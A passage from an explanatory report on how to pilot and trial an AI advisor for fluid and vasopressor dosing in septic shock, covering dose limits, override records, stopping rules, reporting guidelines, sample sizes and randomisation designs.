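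With 400 patients, the first condition allows no severe cases, because even one would put the bound above 1%. The advisor in the earlier data-path example would fail the second condition, because its vasopressor level differed between the two records in a quarter of such cases. These thresholds are strict, but they only work as entry conditions if the team doesn't relax them after seeing the results.

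The software could withhold any recommendation above 500 mL of fluid in four hours, or any that changes norepinephrine by more than 0.1 µg/kg/min at once. It also needs a limit on the total dose, because small doses add up. With a ceiling of 2 litres of fluid a day, an advisor that kept recommending 400 mL would have to stop after five doses. Specialists would need to set these limits and allow for exceptions such as heavy bleeding.

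When a recommendation exceeds a limit, the screen should show no dose. If a data error leads the advisor to recommend 1.0 µg/kg/min and the software reduces this to the highest permitted dose, physicians will see a plausible number that came from a faulty calculation. The log should keep the original recommendation so that the team can investigate it.

To study overrides, the team needs to know what the physician planned before opening the advice, what the advisor recommended, what the physician ordered and what the patient received for each decision. Asking for the plan first helps show whether the advice changed the physician's mind or matched what they already intended, but no physician should have to fill in a form before treating a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing.

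These records also prevent misleading claims about acceptance. Suppose the advisor makes 830 recommendations and physicians open 500 of them. In 300 cases the physician had already planned the same dose. In the other 200, physicians accept the advice in full 80 times, accept part of it 60 times and reject it 60 times. A report should give all the counts, because the team could otherwise report only that physicians ended up with the advised dose in 76% of opened cases (380 of 500), that they accepted it in full in 40% of disagreements (80 of 200), or that it fully changed the plan in 10% of all cases (80 of 830).

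A physician who rejects advice should be able to choose a reason from a short list that includes an examination finding, a wrong value in the record and an unsuitable dose. If a value is wrong, the data feed needs repair. Repeated rejections because of ultrasound findings would suggest that the advisor lacks information it needs.

**Stopping rules.** The team should pause the pilot at once if a patient is seriously injured after a physician changed a dose because of the advice, or if the screen shows one patient's advice beside another's bed. The team can also agree in advance to stop after hazardous recommendations have reached the screen for a set number of patients. A rule to stop at the second such patient would halt a 48-patient pilot about 8% of the time if the true rate were 1% of patients, 70% of the time if it were 5% and 96% of the time if it were 10%.

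Deaths are less useful as an automatic trigger because about 14 of the 48 patients would probably die anyway. Reviewers independent of the developers should assess whether the advice contributed to each death.

**Reporting.** DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for early, small-scale clinical studies of AI decision support. It has 17 items specific to AI, made up of 28 parts, and 10 general ones. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, a review of AI studies in eye disease, reprints the checklist and uses it to score published reports. Several items matter especially for a sepsis pilot:

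| DECIDE-AI topic | What the sepsis team would report |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Which patients and physicians the advisor is for, and when they use it |
| Users | Physicians' seniority and the training they received |
| AI system | Software version, inputs, dose limits and appearance of the screen |
| Implementation | How often physicians opened the advice, and how it changed their work |
| Modifications | Every change to the software during the pilot |
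| Human-computer agreement | Accepted, partly accepted and rejected advice, with reasons |
| Safety and errors | Hazardous advice, faults and any resulting harm |
| Human factors | Ease of use, and how use changed with experience |

A team can complete the checklist and still have an unsafe advisor, because the checklist covers what to report and sets no standard for the results.

### Why effectiveness needs randomisation

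A pilot cannot show whether the advisor saves lives. Even if patients do better when their physicians accept the advice, the comparison is confounded in the same way as in a silent study. Comparing the pilot with the previous year has a different weakness, because staffing, guidelines and the mix of patients may have changed.

If chance decides who gets care with the advice, the groups should differ only by chance at the start. Investigators then compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other, whether or not physicians followed the advice. The number of patients needed in each group is about

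n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the mortality rates without and with the advisor. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference with the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 30% to 27%, this is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.197) / 0.0009, or about 3,550 patients per group.

| Fall in mortality | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| 30% to 25% | 1,250 |
| 30% to 27% | 3,550 |
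| 30% to 29% | 32,600 |

At five patients a week per hospital, enrolling the 7,100 patients in the middle row would take one hospital 27 years and twenty hospitals about 16 months.

The trial may need to be larger still, because physicians won't follow all the advice. Suppose mortality would fall from 30% to 27% if they followed all of it, but they follow only 40% of the advice that differs from their own plans. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, mortality falls only to 28.8%, and the trial needs about 22,600 patients per group. This is a good reason to measure acceptance in the pilot.

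Recent evidence also suggests that large effects are unlikely. The ARISE FLUIDS trial randomised 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock to less fluid and early vasopressors or to more fluid and later vasopressors. *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*, from St Emlyn's, gives the main outcome as days alive and out of hospital by day 90. One physician who reviewed the trial for the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal called the results in the two groups "nearly identical". An advisor could still help by identifying which patients need which approach, but it is unlikely to achieve much by moving all patients towards the same one.

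*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reports ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients in total. Eight improved some aspect of care, such as how early staff recognised deterioration, but only two reported lower mortality. One of those two tested a sepsis prediction model and the other tested an early-warning system, so neither tested a dosing advisor.

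Days without a vasopressor would be a poor outcome for testing this advisor, even though it needs fewer patients. The advisor can change the result directly by recommending less of the drug, whether or not patients benefit.

### Randomising patients, physicians or units

A trial that randomises individual patients usually needs the fewest participants. In a trial described in Power's *AI Assistance for Critical Illness*, the admitting team sees a language model's suggestions for one group of patients. Researchers may still run the model for the other group, but they do not share its output. A sepsis trial could do the same, and its control group would in effect be a silent study.

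The same physicians treat both groups in the trial, so if the advisor often recommends early norepinephrine, they may start to give it earlier to everyone. If this gives the control group a fifth of the benefit, the difference in mortality shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.4, and the trial needs about 11,000 patients in total instead of 7,100.

Randomising physicians reduces this problem. Clinical Trials Arena reports a trial that randomised 66 physicians, who treated 301 patients, to test a language model's feedback on how well they followed a sepsis protocol. Randomising physicians works less well when treatment lasts several days. If each patient has one day physician and one night physician, and each physician is randomised separately, about half the patients will receive a mixture of care with and without the advisor. A pilot at Seoul National University Hospital, listed in Tundra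 Space's *Generative AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support for Medical Intensive Care Unit Physicians*, assigned physicians to work with or without AI for a period and then switched them. This lets investigators compare each physician's work with and without AI, but physicians who start with the AI may still use what they learned from it after the switch.

Randomising whole units or hospitals separates the two kinds of care more fully, but patients in the same hospital tend to have more similar outcomes. VASSPR, a trial of when to add vasopressin, takes this approach. In their *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial (2025), Peltan, Groat and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.003 between patients in the same hospital, based on past records. If each hospital contributed 355 patients to the advisor trial, the design effect would be 1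 + 354 × 0.003, or 2.06, so the trial would need about 14,600 patients from 41 hospitals instead of 7,100 from 20. On these assumptions, randomising patients is more efficient unless the control group receives more than about 30% of the advisor's benefit.

VASSPR reduces this disadvantage by having its 13 hospitals switch between two strategies every month, so that each hospital serves as its own comparison. The team planned for 2,050 patients, enough to detect a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. An independent board reviewed safety every six months and could recommend stopping early for benefit only if the difference was extreme. Switching is easy when the strategy is a setting in the ordering system, but physicians who had used an advisor would carry what they had learned into the months without it.

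Hospitals in VASSPR also enrolled patients without individual consent, partly because both strategies were within the range of usual care. A trial of an advisor that recommends unusual doses would have a weaker case for waiving consent.

### Testing the timing of vasopressin

The Cleveland Clinic is using decision support to run a randomised trial, but without a learned advisor. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock (CASPER-Pilot)* describes a plan to enrol 300 patients already on norepinephrine. The hospital's record system assigns each patient to one of two groups and alerts the physician when the norepinephrine dose reaches that group's range, which is 10 to 20 micrograms a minute for early vasopressin and 20 to 35 for standard timing.

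The trial mainly tests whether alerts can produce two groups that actually start vasopressin at different times. Clinical outcomes are secondary, which is appropriate for a trial of this size. The trial started on 29 April 2025 and has an estimated completion date of 1 May 2026, according to WhichTrial's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. Decentrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* lists it as still recruiting when the Cleveland Clinic updated the entry in March 2026.

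For an 80 kg patient, the early range is about 0.13 to 0.25 µg/kg/min and the standard range is 0.25 to 0.44. The median starting points in OVISS were 0.20 for the learned rule, which falls in the early range, and 0.37 for clinicians, which falls in the standard range. The Cleveland trial is therefore relevant to whether starting vasopressin earlier helps, but it can't show whether a rule that chooses when to start for each patient does better, because every patient in a group has the same threshold.

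If a fixed early threshold saved lives, an advisor would be worth using only if it did better. A trial that compared the advisor only with usual care could not separate the benefit of individual dosing from the benefit of treating everyone earlier. Investigators could add a third group whose physicians receive a simple alert at a fixed dose. But if mortality were 28% with the alert and 27% with the advisor, they would need about 31,300 patients in each of those two groups to detect that difference.
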